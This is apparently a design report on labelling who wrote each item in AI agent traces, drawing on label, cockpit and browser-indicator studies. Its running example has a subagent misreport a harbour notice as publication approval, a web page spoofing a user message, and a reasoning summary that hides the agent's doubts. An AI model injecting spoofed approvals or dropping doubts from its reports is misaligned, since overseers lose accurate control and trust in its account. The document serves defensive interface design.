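Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Each post had an image made by a person or by AI and a caption that made a true or false claim. One group saw no labels, a second saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image, and a third saw the same label applied with some mistakes. Everyone judged whether the captions were true.

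The label described only the image, but people used it to judge the claim. Labels made people slightly better at rejecting false claims that came with AI images, from 82.1% to 84.9%. They also made people less willing to believe true claims with AI images, and more willing to believe false claims with human-made images, which had no label. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, but just as confident. They kept relying on the labels even when some were wrong.

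The extra belief in unlabelled posts resembles the implied truth effect, which researchers first found with fact-checking warnings. When some items have a warning, people assume that the rest have passed a check. According to the literature review in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. But Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that Altay and Gilardi found no such effect from AI labels on news headlines, which are more like a trace than images are.

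Labels affect how people judge a text more reliably than they affect what people conclude from it. Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether an AI label makes text seem less accurate. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested this on a representative sample of British adults and found that it does, with few wider effects. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. The messages were about equally persuasive whether the label named an AI model, a human expert or nobody. An overseer could likewise see that a claim came from a subagent, consider it slightly less accurate, and still act on it.

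Marks of authenticity have a similar weakness. Some cameras and editing programs attach signed information about an image's origin and edits, which a platform can show beside the image. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a study by Feng and colleagues in which people confused the credibility of such an indicator with the credibility of the content. A green tick beside a source's name in a trace could cause the same confusion.

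Many people never notice the labels. In *Signals of Provenance*, Ide, Park and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 sighted and 13 blind or low-vision people as they looked at AI-made media on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. YouTube's explanation appeared only after the user expanded the description, and just one person in each group found it. Instagram alternated its AI label with the post's location in the same spot. One participant said that someone who saw "New York" there would have no reason to look again.

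### Choosing cues for a trace

A designer can show authorship with words, colour, typeface or position.

| Cue | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Word label | Can name any number of authors, and a screen reader can speak it | Takes up space and is slower to scan |
| Colour | Shows at a glance how much of a page one author wrote | Only a few colours are easy to tell apart, and some people cannot distinguish them |
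| Typeface | Needs no extra space, and programmers already associate fixed-width type with program output | Others have to learn what it means, and screen readers usually leave it out |
| Position | Gives the eye a fixed place to look, and gives memory a location | Disappears when someone copies the text, and narrow screens leave little room for it |

Only words can distinguish ten authors, so a word label in a fixed place should identify each one. Colour and position can also mark the few most important distinctions, such as between the user's messages and everything else. The source monitoring framework predicts that authors will be easier to remember when they differ in several ways at once, but none of these studies tested that prediction on a trace.

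The label should name an author and leave out any judgement. Höltervennhoff and colleagues report earlier findings that people correctly connect "AI Generated" with AI, but take "Manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead. "Port authority's website, writer unknown" gives only information the harness has, while "Trusted source" and "unsafe content" add judgements to it.

The author's name should always be visible, because few people expand a description or open a citation. Details such as the full web address can appear when the overseer clicks. Some writers using HaLLMark wanted to switch the highlighting off during long sessions, and PaperTrail's users complained of clutter. It is therefore reasonable to let overseers turn colour off, as long as the names stay visible.

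A label can cover a whole message, a sentence or a phrase. An item needs only one label if it came from one author through one channel. Labels for whole items are also the most reliable, because the harness records them directly. An item that joins text from several authors needs a label on each part. HaLLMark can label pasted text separately because it records the paste. Its designers also tried to detect text that the model had merely influenced, using a similarity score and an AI-text classifier, but gave up because the results were unreliable.

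Summaries and reports need links from phrases to sources, since their author's name doesn't show where a claim came from. Software usually has to guess these links, though not the author's name. The interface should therefore label them "possible source" and leave a phrase visibly unlinked when the software finds no source.

Labelling only web pages and other outside material would keep the screen tidier and direct attention to the most likely source of an attack. But overseers might then assume that the agent's own summaries and its subagents' reports had been checked, because they had no labels. The evidence for this effect comes from social media and is mixed, but labelling every item avoids the problem and has few drawbacks if the labels are short. Outside content can still have its own border. When the harness does not know who wrote an item, the label should mark the author as unknown,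 because a missing label could mean anything. The real labels also need protection from imitation, since a web page can contain text that looks like a label.

### Colour-blind and screen-reader users

Common forms of colour blindness make red, orange and green hard to tell apart. HaLLMark uses orange for AI-written text and green for AI-influenced text. InkSync's audit view marks passages green for "Verified", red for "Incorrect" and orange for "Not Sure", so a colour-blind auditor could take a false statement for a confirmed one. Blue and orange are easier to distinguish, and a difference in lightness also helps. A written label is still necessary, even for people with full colour vision; one writer who used HaLLMark described its orange highlighting as yellow.

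Screen readers turn a page into speech or braille, and their users often move through it from heading to heading. None of the blind or low-vision people Ide and colleagues interviewed noticed a watermark or came across the platforms' one-line labels. One participant blamed the lack of proper headings. Another wanted a heading to mark AI-generated content, with the explanation underneath.

In a trace, each item can have a heading that begins with its author, so that a screen reader user hears "Subagent" before the report. The heading must be real text, because a screen reader cannot read words inside a picture. The phrase links in the medical summaries, the data summaries and Ding's citations all revealed their sources when the reader pointed with a mouse. Keyboard users need a way to reach the same links, and each link should have a spoken name, such as "possible source: port authority's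 website".

One participant in Ide's interviews could not follow the screen reader because a video was playing at the same time. An agent that adds a new item every few seconds could cause a similar problem if the interface announced each one aloud. It is better for the interface to let the overseer finish the current item and then announce how many new ones there are, interrupting only for an approval request.

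### Three items of the publishing session

The user's instruction to proofread the harbour article and not publish it gets the label "User, typed, 10:00". "Typed" distinguishes it from pasted text. Only the user's messages in the trace have a blue bar down the left edge, so an overseer can find them quickly by scrolling. An overseer using a screen reader can find them by their headings.

The port authority's notice about a dredging survey gets the label "Port authority's website, writer unknown", and a thin border marks it as outside content. Its address and fetch time appear on request. A red "untrusted" badge would be a poor choice here because the notice is accurate and the false statement is in the subagent's report. An interface that labelled only outside content would put no badge on that report.

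The report in which the subagent mistook the notice for approval of the article gets the label "Subagent, 10:09". Its two sentences rest on different evidence, so each needs its own link. "All 12 links work" leads to the results of the twelve page fetches. "Publication approved" leads to the notice, where the harness found similar wording, and that link reads "possible source, matched by wording". The link opens the whole paragraph of the notice, including the sentence about the survey, because the words "approved for publishing" on their own would seem to confirm the report.

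## Showing subagents, summaries and shared control

An author label works best on an item that one author wrote and nobody has since shortened or moved. Much of what an overseer reads in a long session doesn't meet those conditions. A subagent works in a separate conversation and sends back only a report. A summary restates what many authors wrote in one author's words. When a person takes over from the agent partway through a task, the finished work has two authors.

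### Three layouts for subagents

An interface can list a subagent's steps in the main transcript, fold them under the call that started the subagent, or give each agent its own pane.

| Layout | Easy to see | Hard to see |
|---|---|---|
| Flat transcript | The order of events across all agents | Which steps belong together when several subagents run at once |
| Nested steps | Which agent started a subagent, with what task, and what came back | What two subagents did at the same moment, and anything inside a closed fold |
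| One pane per agent | What each agent is doing now | How a sentence got from one agent to another |

In the magazine session, the main agent asked a subagent to check links, and the subagent's report included the words "Publication approved". A nested display can keep the task and the report visible while collapsing the steps between them. The overseer would then see a request about links followed by an answer about publication, which is a good reason to expand those steps. With separate panes, the overseer would see the approval in the main agent's pane and have to search the others to find where it came from.

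Claude Code combines these layouts. According to Anthropic, the main transcript shows each delegation as one row with the subagent's name and a short task description. A panel under the input box lists running subagents as a tree, because subagents can start their own, by default up to three levels below the main conversation. Opening a row shows that subagent's transcript. Claude Code can also run several full sessions as a team. Osmani's *Claude Code Swarms* describes two ways to view them, either in a single terminal where the user switches between agents or in a separate pane for each agent.

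When a subagent succeeds, Claude Code immediately removes its row from the panel. A hint about reopening the transcript stays for 30 seconds, and recent versions can reopen some transcripts later. This timing is awkward for an overseer, because the main agent starts to rely on the subagent's report only after the subagent has finished.

Nesting subagents also adds layers of paraphrase. In an interactive terminal session, only the top-level subagent's summary returns to the main agent. A finding from a third-level subagent therefore passes through two other agents' reports before the main agent describes it to the user, and any of these agents could drop a qualification.

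According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, the company's coding agent Codex instead starts subagents by default only when the user asks for them, so the user at least knows they exist. Codex waits for all the results and then gives one consolidated response. The command `/agent` opens the individual threads. In OpenAI's example, six subagents each review a code change for a different kind of problem. A reader of the consolidated response may not know whether a security warning quotes the subagent that found the problem or is the main agent's paraphrase, so each point should link to the report behind it.

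Users can also be wrong about who wrote a subagent's instructions. In Claude Code, a user can type @ and a subagent's name to have that subagent do a task, but the message still goes to the main agent, which writes the subagent's instructions. The trace should show those instructions under the main agent's name, with the user's message as their source.

### AgentGUI and AgentClick

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source interface that draws running agents as workers at desks in a pixel-art office. Subagents appear as small figures beside the desk of the agent that started them, and the user can expand each one to read its trace. An activity feed uses different visual cues for the model's reasoning and replies, its tool requests, and the tool results. Other tabs show how long each step took, the terminal commands, and a detailed debugging log.

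Separating requests from results is useful because the model wrote the request and something else produced the result. But these cues show only an item's type. A test program's output and the text of a stranger's web page are both tool results, so each still needs an author's name.

In the user study, eight people answered questions about two recorded runs, one in AgentGUI and one in Hermes Dashboard, the standard viewer for the agent that produced the runs. They averaged 90 seconds per question and answered 93% correctly with AgentGUI, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard, although one dashboard score of 50% accounts for part of the difference in accuracy. The clearest time savings were on questions about how long the agent had spent on each activity (59 seconds saved) and which files it had produced (74 seconds saved). No question category covered authorship, and the quiz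 told participants where to look for the information. The study therefore shows that a better layout helps people find information faster, but not that it helps them notice a misattribution.

AgentGUI also adds another author to the session, a second model called the manager. The manager can audit an agent's work when the user asks, or at set intervals while an unfinished agent is idle. It divides the task into criteria it can verify, collects evidence from the transcript and files, and judges each criterion. It then writes a report and either marks the session as solved or prompts the agent to continue based on the audit.

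Zhao and colleagues tested the manager on a task with 15 deliverables, using worker models of four sizes and 50 runs for each. One audit raised the completion rate for every size, for instance from 44% to 78% for a model with 4 billion parameters. The scoring program checked only that the deliverables existed, so the completion rate doesn't measure whether their contents were correct.

The manager's prompt takes the place of a user's message. If the trace showed it in the user's colour, a reviewer might conclude that a person had checked the work and asked for more. A label such as "Manager model, automatic audit" would prevent this. For the same reason, "solved" should look different depending on whether the manager or a person decided it.

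*AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) presents a browser interface for agents that normally run in a terminal. It displays a plan as cards, one per step, each with a type such as tool call, file operation or code execution. The user can edit, reorder or delete the cards before the agent starts. Another view shows the steps the agent has taken and highlights tool calls, failed attempts and recoveries from errors.

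The agent supplies the content of the plan cards, following AgentClick's written instructions for submitting its plan in the right format. A card marked "file operation" therefore shows the agent's description of the step, which could be wrong. The interface should attribute that description to the agent. After the step runs, the harness can add the tool and file it recorded.

When a user edits a card, it has two authors. In one demonstration, Claude Code planned the training of an image classifier, and the user added a requirement to save the model's progress at regular intervals. The card then contained both the agent's description of the step and the user's requirement. Separate fields would show that only the requirement was the user's instruction. Zhuang and colleagues offer three such demonstrations as illustrations and did not run a user study.

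### What condensed views leave out

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people who were new to agents try everyday tasks with two commercial products, Operator and Manus. Some participants wanted only the final result, while others wanted progress updates. Both groups found the logs hard to read because dense, uniform text buried the important steps. Condensing a log can therefore help an overseer, but it often removes the evidence of who wrote what.

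By default, Manus printed a detailed log of its actions with links to intermediate results, while Operator, which is now part of ChatGPT's agent, showed a preview of its computer inside a fairly plain chat. When a website blocked Operator, it usually froze without an error message, and many users did not realise anything had gone wrong.

Claude Code also condenses what it shows by default. The table draws on Anthropic's *Fullscreen rendering*, *Interactive mode* and release notes. The entry for reasoning comes from *Always show thinking*, which describes an unofficial patch for people who want to read all of the reasoning.

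| Content | Default view in Claude Code |
|---|---|
| Tool results | Folded if long, and the user can click to expand them |
| Calls to connected services | One line, such as "Called slack 3 times" |
| The model's reasoning | A placeholder reading "Thinking" |
| Notices that a background hook (a script the user has set up) has finished | Hidden |

According to Anthropic, a folded message from another agent appears as a dim line that names the sender without showing the text. Qwen's *Compact Mode Design*, a comparison by the team behind a competing coding agent, found that Claude Code never hides permission requests.

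Collapsing steps usually hides which sources the agent used. Claude Code used to list each file it read, but now shows a line such as "Read 3 files", according to the blog post *ultrathink ultraquiet claude shortens output*. Some users objected on the forum Hacker News. A Claude Code developer posting as bcherny replied that the verbose mode setting would show the file paths again, but the condensed view would remain the default.

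In the magazine session, a line reading "Opened 12 pages" would hide the port authority's notice among eleven other pages. A better line would count items by author, such as "12 outside pages, 3 messages from the subagent". The interface should also expand any item that a pending approval request depends on.

When one model summarises another's reasoning, it can easily leave out doubts. Suppose the main agent's reasoning was "The report mentions approval but doesn't name an approver, and the user said not to publish. It was probably the editor." A summary might read "Confirmed approval and prepared deployment." The overseer would then miss the best warning in the trace. The summary's label should name the model that wrote it and link to the original reasoning where the product permits it. Even the original may not faithfully describe how the agent reached its decision.

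**Replaced turns.** After compaction, Claude Code's fullscreen mode lets the user scroll up to every earlier message, although the agent has only a summary of them. An overseer who scrolls up and finds "do not publish" could reasonably assume that the agent still has that instruction. A line at the point of compaction could read "The agent now has only a summary of everything above", with a link to the summary. AgentClick lets the user edit the summary before the agent saves it, and an edited summary has both the model and the user as authors.

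The screen can also show text that the agent never received. According to Anthropic, the `/btw` command in Claude Code asks a side question, and neither the question nor the answer enters the conversation history. An optional feature has a side agent reread the session and show the user notes about things they may have missed. The main agent doesn't see these notes unless the user sends them. A user who reads a warning in a note may assume that the agent has read it too, so each note should be labeled "not sent to the agent".

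When a user returns to a session after a break, Claude Code by default shows a one-line recap of at most 400 characters. This recap adds another author to the session. The user probably reads it first, so it needs a label identifying it as generated text.

If the overseer cannot see the harness's system reminder that a file has changed, the agent seems to reread the file for no reason. Showing every notice in full would fill the screen, but a short line such as "2 notices from the harness" is enough to show the overseer that something else influenced the agent.

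### How common these displays are

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines 22 publicly available agent systems, including Claude Code, Cursor, Manus and Operator, and groups their interface elements into six patterns that regulators might require. It does not count how many systems use each pattern, so it gives only a rough idea of how common the patterns are.

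| Pattern | What it offers the overseer | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Visible thoughts, plans and actions | A step-by-step record | Many developers show their agents' thoughts |
| Control transfer | A way to interrupt the agent or take over | No frequency given; examples include Operator, ChatGPT's agent, Cocoa and Orca |
| Watch mode | Direct supervision on sensitive sites, while the agent collects less information | No frequency given; examples include Operator and ChatGPT's agent |
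| Custom rules | A say in how the agent acts and when it asks for approval | No frequency given |
| Editable memory | A way to correct what the agent has stored | No frequency given; examples include Cursor and Gumbo |
| Sandbox display | A sign that the agent is working in an isolated environment, and whether the isolation still holds | Many show the isolation, but few show its condition |

None of the six patterns requires an interface to name the author of each item. A product could have all of them and still present a subagent's report as the main agent's own finding. Feng and colleagues recommend that regulators start with the patterns developers have the least commercial reason to adopt, giving the condition of the sandbox as an example. Developers may also have little commercial reason to add author labels, since mislabelled text rarely stops a product from working.

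### Mixed initiative and mode confusion

A mixed-initiative interface lets a person and a machine each start, change or take over parts of a task. Eric Horvitz set out twelve principles for such interfaces in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His example was LookOut, a program that read emails in Microsoft Outlook, estimated whether the user would want to schedule a meeting, and offered to help. The principles ask designers to:

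- automate where it adds real value over doing the task by hand
- allow for uncertainty about the user's goals
- consider the user's attention when timing an offer of help
- weigh the costs and benefits of acting
- ask the user about important uncertainties
- let the user start and stop the service directly
- keep the cost of wrong guesses low
- do less when the goal is less certain
- let the user refine the machine's result
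- follow social norms
- remember recent interactions
- keep learning from the user's behaviour

Horvitz expressed the decision to act as a probability threshold. In a simplified form, let *b* be the benefit of an action the user wants and *c* the harm of one the user doesn't want, both compared with doing nothing. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the action, acting is worthwhile when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*). If an unwanted action would do nine times as much harm as a wanted one would do good, the system should act only when it is more than 90% sure the user wants the action. The system can also ask the user, which makes most sense when *p* is neither very high nor very low.

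LookOut offered one kind of help to one person, who could easily tell what the program had done. Longer, more automated tasks make it harder to know what the machine is doing, and aviation has decades of experience with that problem. An autopilot has many modes, and the same input can have different effects depending on which is active. Mode confusion happens when the crew believe the automation is in one mode but it is in another.

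A well-known example is the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992, which killed 87 people. One leading explanation is that the crew entered "33", intending a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but in the active mode this set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute, which was far too steep.

People sometimes miss a mode even when it is displayed. In *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (2007), Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tracked the eyes of 20 airline pilots flying a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots often failed to verify modes they had selected themselves and often missed changes the automation made, although the cockpit displayed both. Their tasks differ from overseeing an agent, but the result is a reason not to rely on a small status label in a corner of the screen.

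Coding agents can cause the same kind of confusion in several ways. In Claude Code, pressing Shift+Tab moves to the next permission mode, and the modes differ in how much the agent can do without asking. A subagent's definition file can specify a permission mode, but if the main conversation is in one of the more permissive modes, such as auto mode, the subagent runs in that mode instead. The interface should therefore show the mode each agent is actually running in.

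The same text can also go to different agents. When a user opens a subagent's transcript in Claude Code, messages go to that subagent, but some commands still affect the main conversation. Claude Code asks for confirmation before running `/clear` there and refuses to run `/model`. Anthropic also reports fixing a bug that affected messages typed while the user was viewing a running subagent. The bug hid those messages and attributed them to the parent AI. Always labeling the input box with the recipient, such as "Message to link checker", would show users who will receive their message as they type.

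### Plans that the person and the agent both change

*PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface for an agent that works with a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard. The agent's plan stays on the screen throughout the task, and both the user and the system can propose changes to it. Magentic-UI and several other research systems also have editable plans, but Plover focuses on changing a plan after the agent has begun to act.

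A status bar labels the plan as Draft, Proposal or Locked. The user can regenerate a plan before work starts, then approve a version to lock it for execution. Later changes appear as proposals next to the current plan, with a short list of differences, instead of silently overwriting it. The bar separately shows whether the system is planning, executing, paused or waiting for the user. Showing the plan's status separately from the system's activity is helpful because an agent can be executing a locked plan while a proposed change awaits approval.

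Venkatesan and colleagues describe the plan at time *t* as a pair (*C*, *U*), where *C* contains the completed steps and *U* the remaining steps. An update may change *U* but not *C*, so neither the user nor the model can rewrite the record of completed steps by editing the plan.

The user can prompt a revision by editing steps, typing an instruction or drawing on a screenshot. The system can also start a revision when the agent seems stuck. It treats the agent as stuck only if the agent is repeating its actions and the screen is hardly changing. The system then marks the current step as failed and proposes a way to recover, with a short reason.

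A timeline keeps every approved version of the plan and labels it with its cause: initial plan, manual regeneration, instruction update, annotation update or automatic replanning. These labels show what prompted a change, but not always who wrote it. For example, if the user types "skip this step and go to export", the planner model writes the new steps. A complete label would be "Planner model, at the user's request, 10:14", with the user's instruction beside it.

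Plover also displays a list of "derived constraints", the model's inferred summary of what the user wants. Users may mistake these for their own instructions, so the list should appear under the model's name.

Feedback from six people who tried an early prototype informed the design. They had trouble understanding how plans changed, and all of them found they could point out a location more precisely by drawing on a screenshot than by describing it in words. No user study has tested the finished system. For the main evaluation, the first author repaired 26 tasks that the agent had failed or only partly completed. Of these, 23 improved and 17 succeeded completely, with about two interventions per task. Venkatesan and colleagues call this an upper bound because an expert who knew the system made the corrections. They also warn that a visible plan could make users too ready to accept reports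 of progress.

### Labelling a takeover

Authorship is hardest to record when a user takes direct control of the computer. Plover allows this but doesn't yet add what the user did to the plan, so the next step may depend on a change that the plan doesn't contain.

People can also misunderstand the handover. In the study by Shome and colleagues, Operator repeatedly asked users to take over so they could sign in to Google Slides. Users misread this as a request to make the slides themselves. "You're throwing the job back at me," one participant complained. A takeover request should state the one thing the user needs to do and what the agent will do afterwards.

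Suppose the magazine's user later decides to publish the article, and the agent needs them to sign in to the website. While signed in, the user also corrects a photo caption. The trace could show the following:

| Time | Author | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 11:02 | Main agent | Asks the user to sign in, after which it will open the article's draft page |
| 11:03 | Harness | User took control of the browser |
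| 11:03–11:06 | User | Signed in (typing not recorded); one caption changed |
| 11:06 | Harness | User returned control to the agent |
| 11:06 | Main agent | Reads the page again before continuing |

The harness writes the two boundary entries when it registers the button presses, and everything between them is the user's work. The log should leave out passwords but mark the omission, so that a later reader doesn't mistake the gap for inactivity. The harness can find the changed caption by comparing the page before and after the takeover. If it can't compare them, the entry should read "User acted here, changes unknown".

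After the handover, the agent's steps carry its own label again, but they start from a page that the user has changed. Reading the page again gives the agent a chance to notice the new caption and records the changed page as a source for what it does next. If the agent later restores the old caption, a reviewer can see that it overwrote the user's correction.

During the takeover, the screen should make it obvious who is in control. Given the cockpit results, a coloured border around the whole browser and a large "Return control to the agent" button seem safer than a small icon. The agent should not be able to act until the user presses that button, because otherwise the harness could not distinguish the user's actions from the agent's.

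Edits to shared files are harder to attribute, because the user and the agent may edit them at the same time. Claude Code's `/diff` command shows the agent's edits together with any other changes the user hasn't yet committed (saved to the project's history). It can also show the agent's edits for each turn, but that view leaves out changes the agent made by running a shell command. A reviewer who treats it as a complete list would credit some of the agent's work to the user. An interface can reduce the problem by recording the files before and after each command the agent runs. If the user was editing the same file while a command ran, the accurate label is "user or agent".

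## Keeping agent content from imitating the interface

The label "User, typed, 10:00" identifies a message's author only if the harness alone can put those words in that place. Suppose a web page in the magazine session had contained the line "User, typed, 10:08" and, below it, "Fine to publish now". If the trace shows labels and content in the same column and typeface, the overseer sees what look like two messages from the user, the second lifting the ban on publishing. The log still attributes the false message to the web page, but the overseer can't tell that from the screen.

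Agent content can imitate the interface without an attacker. A model that summarises a trace may copy the labels along with the text. The "Please deploy" message that Claude attributed to Dwyer read like something a user would type.

Chats and terminals are especially vulnerable to imitation because the agent's text, outside text and the real controls share one surface. A chat window displays the model's output as headings, tables and links, and the interface often builds its own notices from the same elements. A terminal receives a single stream of characters, some of which are commands to change colour, move the cursor or erase a line. If a harness passes a tool's output straight to the terminal, it can overwrite what is already on screen. Security researchers have documented misleading approval dialogs in released agents.

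Web browsers have had a similar problem since the 1990s. A page's author controls everything inside the page, while the browser controls the strip around it that shows the address and security icons. Experiments on whether people use that strip are also the main evidence for agent interfaces, although none of the participants were overseeing an agent.

### Missing indicators

In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues asked 67 customers of one bank to log in and look up details such as the date of their last statement. One group played a doctor with a test account, a second had the same role plus a paragraph about wanting to protect the password, and the third used their own accounts.

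Software on the laptop altered the login page for the last three tasks. It first removed the padlock and the "https" that indicate an encrypted connection. Next it replaced the site-authentication image, a picture the customer had chosen and the bank showed above the password box, with an upgrade notice that misspelled "maintenance". The bank repeatedly told customers not to log in without the image. Finally, the software replaced the login page with a full-page warning that recommended closing the site. The table shows how many people entered their password anyway, among those whose responses the researchers could confirm.

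| Change to the page | Played a role | Played a role, with security paragraph | Used own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padlock and "https" removed | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 27 of 27 |
| Chosen image removed | 18 of 18 | 17 of 17 | 23 of 25 |
| Full-page warning | 10 of 18 | 12 of 17 | 8 of 22 |

The picture a customer had chosen for a login page should have been hard to imitate because a forger wouldn't know which one it was, but the forger could leave it out and offer an excuse. The blog post *Security Indicators Are Largely Ignored* (2007) suggests this could work because login pages vary so much that most people would assume they had reached one without that feature. Agent interfaces also change between releases, so an overseer could explain away a missing label in the same way.

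The warning stopped more people, but everyone saw the three changes in the same order, so the study cannot compare their strength directly.

In *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators* (2007), Andrew Patrick argued that the study overestimated how often people ignore such signs. The participants, mostly students, sat in a Harvard classroom with a list of banking tasks and were paid $25. People in experiments tend to finish their tasks and do what they think the researchers want. Patrick also suspected that the study had lost its most cautious volunteers, because three people refused to sign the consent form and five said they couldn't remember their login details. Even if all eight had joined the own-account group and refused to log in without the image, 23 of the 33 people in that group would still have entered their passwords.

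Patrick added that the participants may not have seen any risk. A colleague of one of the researchers replied in the comments that this was the point of the study. Another commenter thought that even an 8% reduction in fraud could justify an image that cost the bank very little.

For websites that had passed an extra identity check, browsers displayed the owner's legal name beside the address. In a later field experiment, reported in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019) hid that name from 1% of the users of Chrome's main release and compared them with another 1% who still saw it. Each group included millions of installations. The rate of form submissions was 43.45% with the name and 43.49% without it. People accepted the browser's offer to fill in their card details 55.5% of the time with the name and 55.9% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

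The websites were genuine, so the experiment shows only that people rarely react to a missing name when nothing else looks wrong. Hiding the name reduced how often people opened the browser's site information panel, from 0.25% of page loads to 0.02%. When the name was visible, people may have opened the panel out of curiosity about it or by clicking on it accidentally.

### Imitated indicators

*An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks* (Jackson, Simon and colleagues, 2007) tested what happens when a page draws its own copy of the indicator. The 27 participants first used the real websites of PayPal and Bank of the West, then judged whether each of 12 sites was genuine or fraudulent. Three of the fraudulent pages contained a picture of a complete browser window, with its own address bar and a padlock that opened false certificate details.

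Participants judged these pages genuine 63% of the time. The rate was the same whether or not the fake window matched the computer's colour scheme, and most people had trouble seeing the mismatch even when the researchers pointed it out afterwards. Only three people rejected all three fakes. Two had tried a browser feature that the imitation lacked, and the third refused to trust any pop-up window.

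Participants who had read part of the browser's help file beforehand accepted the false windows more often than the control group did. Several had concluded from the file that the browser would warn them about every fraudulent page. This resembles the implied truth effect that researchers have found with fact-checking warnings.

On a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list, Phillip Hallam-Baker doubted that a browser inside a browser would fool him if it had opened from an email. Staikos (2007) replied that only a customisable interface could prevent the problem, unless users examined the window closely. The study was small, and detection was probably easier than in real life because the researchers had told people to look for fakes.

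Even a genuine indicator helps only people who know what it means. For *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators* (2016), Felt, Reeder and colleagues surveyed 1,329 Chrome users about an icon beside the address of a page they had just visited. Nearly all of the 733 people who answered about the green padlock connected it with security. Of the 596 who answered about the plain page symbol for an unencrypted connection, only 21% said it meant that something was not secure. About 9% connected it with the website's own icon, which on some sites looks almost the same. Most respondents were technology enthusiasts, so the general public probably understands less.

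Felt and colleagues then tested 40 icons and seven wordings on thousands of people, and Chrome adopted the words "Secure" and "Not secure" beside the icons. Expedited Security's *Chrome's 'Secure' indicator was designed to make users proceed on any HTTPS* objects that the tests favoured wording that made people feel safe enough to continue over wording that helped them understand what they were connecting to. The surveys also didn't test whether people would notice an indicator, only whether they understood it.

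People rarely notice a missing indicator, so the safety of an agent interface shouldn't depend on their noticing. It is better to make false controls powerless. If a web page displays a false approval request and the overseer types "yes" into the chat, the harness should record the reply as an ordinary message. Only the real approval button should grant permission for the action. The overseer has still been misled, but the real request must appear before the agent can act.

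Thompson and colleagues recommend warnings that interrupt people rather than indicators people have to look for. A harness could search incoming content for copies of its own labels and show a notice such as "This web page contains text that looks like a message from you". The search would miss reworded copies, and overseers would learn to dismiss the notice after false alarms.

### Reserving a trusted region

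A trusted region is part of the screen that only the harness can write to. It could include a margin for author labels, the current permission mode and a fixed place for approval requests. It should always be visible, so the overseer learns where the real controls are. In a terminal, the harness can reserve the bottom rows if it draws the whole screen itself and never lets a tool write to the terminal directly.

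Names that the harness didn't choose can bring outside text into the region. Felt and colleagues point out that websites add their own icons to browser tabs and that extensions can add icons near the address. In an agent interface, file names, subagent names and model-generated session titles can introduce outside text in the same way. The harness should put its own label before each name, as in "Subagent: link checker", shorten long names, and refuse names such as "User" or "Approved".

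Even when an interface has a trusted region, content can draw a copy of that region inside its own area. Most of Jackson's participants accepted a false browser window even though a real one surrounded it. Felt and colleagues also cite a study by Dhamija and colleagues in which several people thought a padlock mattered more inside the page than in the browser's own frame.

A secret picture or colour would make the region harder to copy, but the bank's images and the mismatched windows show that people may barely notice one. Jackson's participants hadn't been told to check the colours, and the researchers suggest that a personal icon near the address might work better. Real approval requests could also extend across the boundary between the trace and the trusted region. Content confined to the trace could not copy that exactly, although an overseer may not notice the difference.

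### Neutralising content

Neutralising content means changing the displayed copy so that the screen treats all of it as text. In a terminal, the harness can replace control characters, except line breaks and tabs, with visible symbols. In a chat, it can show outside content as plain text and limit the agent's replies to a short list of formats, such as bold text, lists and code blocks. The list should exclude buttons, forms and anything that sets its own position on the screen. A list of permitted formats is safer than a list of forbidden ones because new formatting features stay off until someone has checked them.

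Some characters are invisible, reverse the direction of the text or look like other letters. Jackson and colleagues tested web addresses that imitated real ones, such as "bankofthevvest.com", with two v's in place of the w. People accepted such sites 48% of the time without a warning and 11% of the time when the browser displayed a "suspicious page" warning. The warning may not explain the whole difference, because the pages with and without it imitated different companies. The result is still a good reason for the harness to mark look-alike characters in names and addresses.

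The log should keep the original characters, so that the content digest still matches and a reviewer can see what the display changed. Neutralising too much makes content harder to read, because test programs use colour to mark failures, and Arabic and Hebrew are written right to left. The harness can convert a few known colour codes into its own styles and confine changes of text direction to the item that contains them.

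Neutralising does nothing about ordinary words. "The user has approved this" contains no special characters and is just as false in plain text.

### Framing outside content

The harness has to draw the frame that shows the overseer where outside content begins and ends, and the frame should stay visible however long the content is. If a web page fills several screens, its border and label scroll out of view, so the label should stay at the top of the screen until the last line has passed. In a terminal, marking the start of every line works better than drawing a border above and below the content, because the content can include a copy of the bottom border and appear to end early.

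Some outside content is a working panel with its own buttons. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to servers, which are programs that provide tools or data. An optional extension called MCP Apps lets a server supply an interface panel, such as a form or a chart. The application, called the host or client, displays the panel inside a sandboxed frame. According to Anthropic's protocol documentation, the panel cannot access the page around it.

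The Model Context Protocol (2025) announcement of the proposal lists further protections. Hosts can review a panel's code before showing it, messages between the panel and the host can be logged, and hosts can require the user's approval when a panel tries to run a tool. Requiring approval is a sensible default because a user who presses a button in the panel may misunderstand what it does.

The sandbox limits what a panel can reach, but the panel can still display a convincing fake approval request inside its rectangle. The host should put the server's name outside the rectangle, where the panel's code cannot change it. An overseer who looks only at the middle of the screen may still miss the name.

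### Naming the requester

A tool server can also ask the user for information, which MCP calls elicitation. The specification of 28 July 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), allows two methods. The client can display a form, or it can send the user to a web page. Clients must:

- make it clear which server is asking
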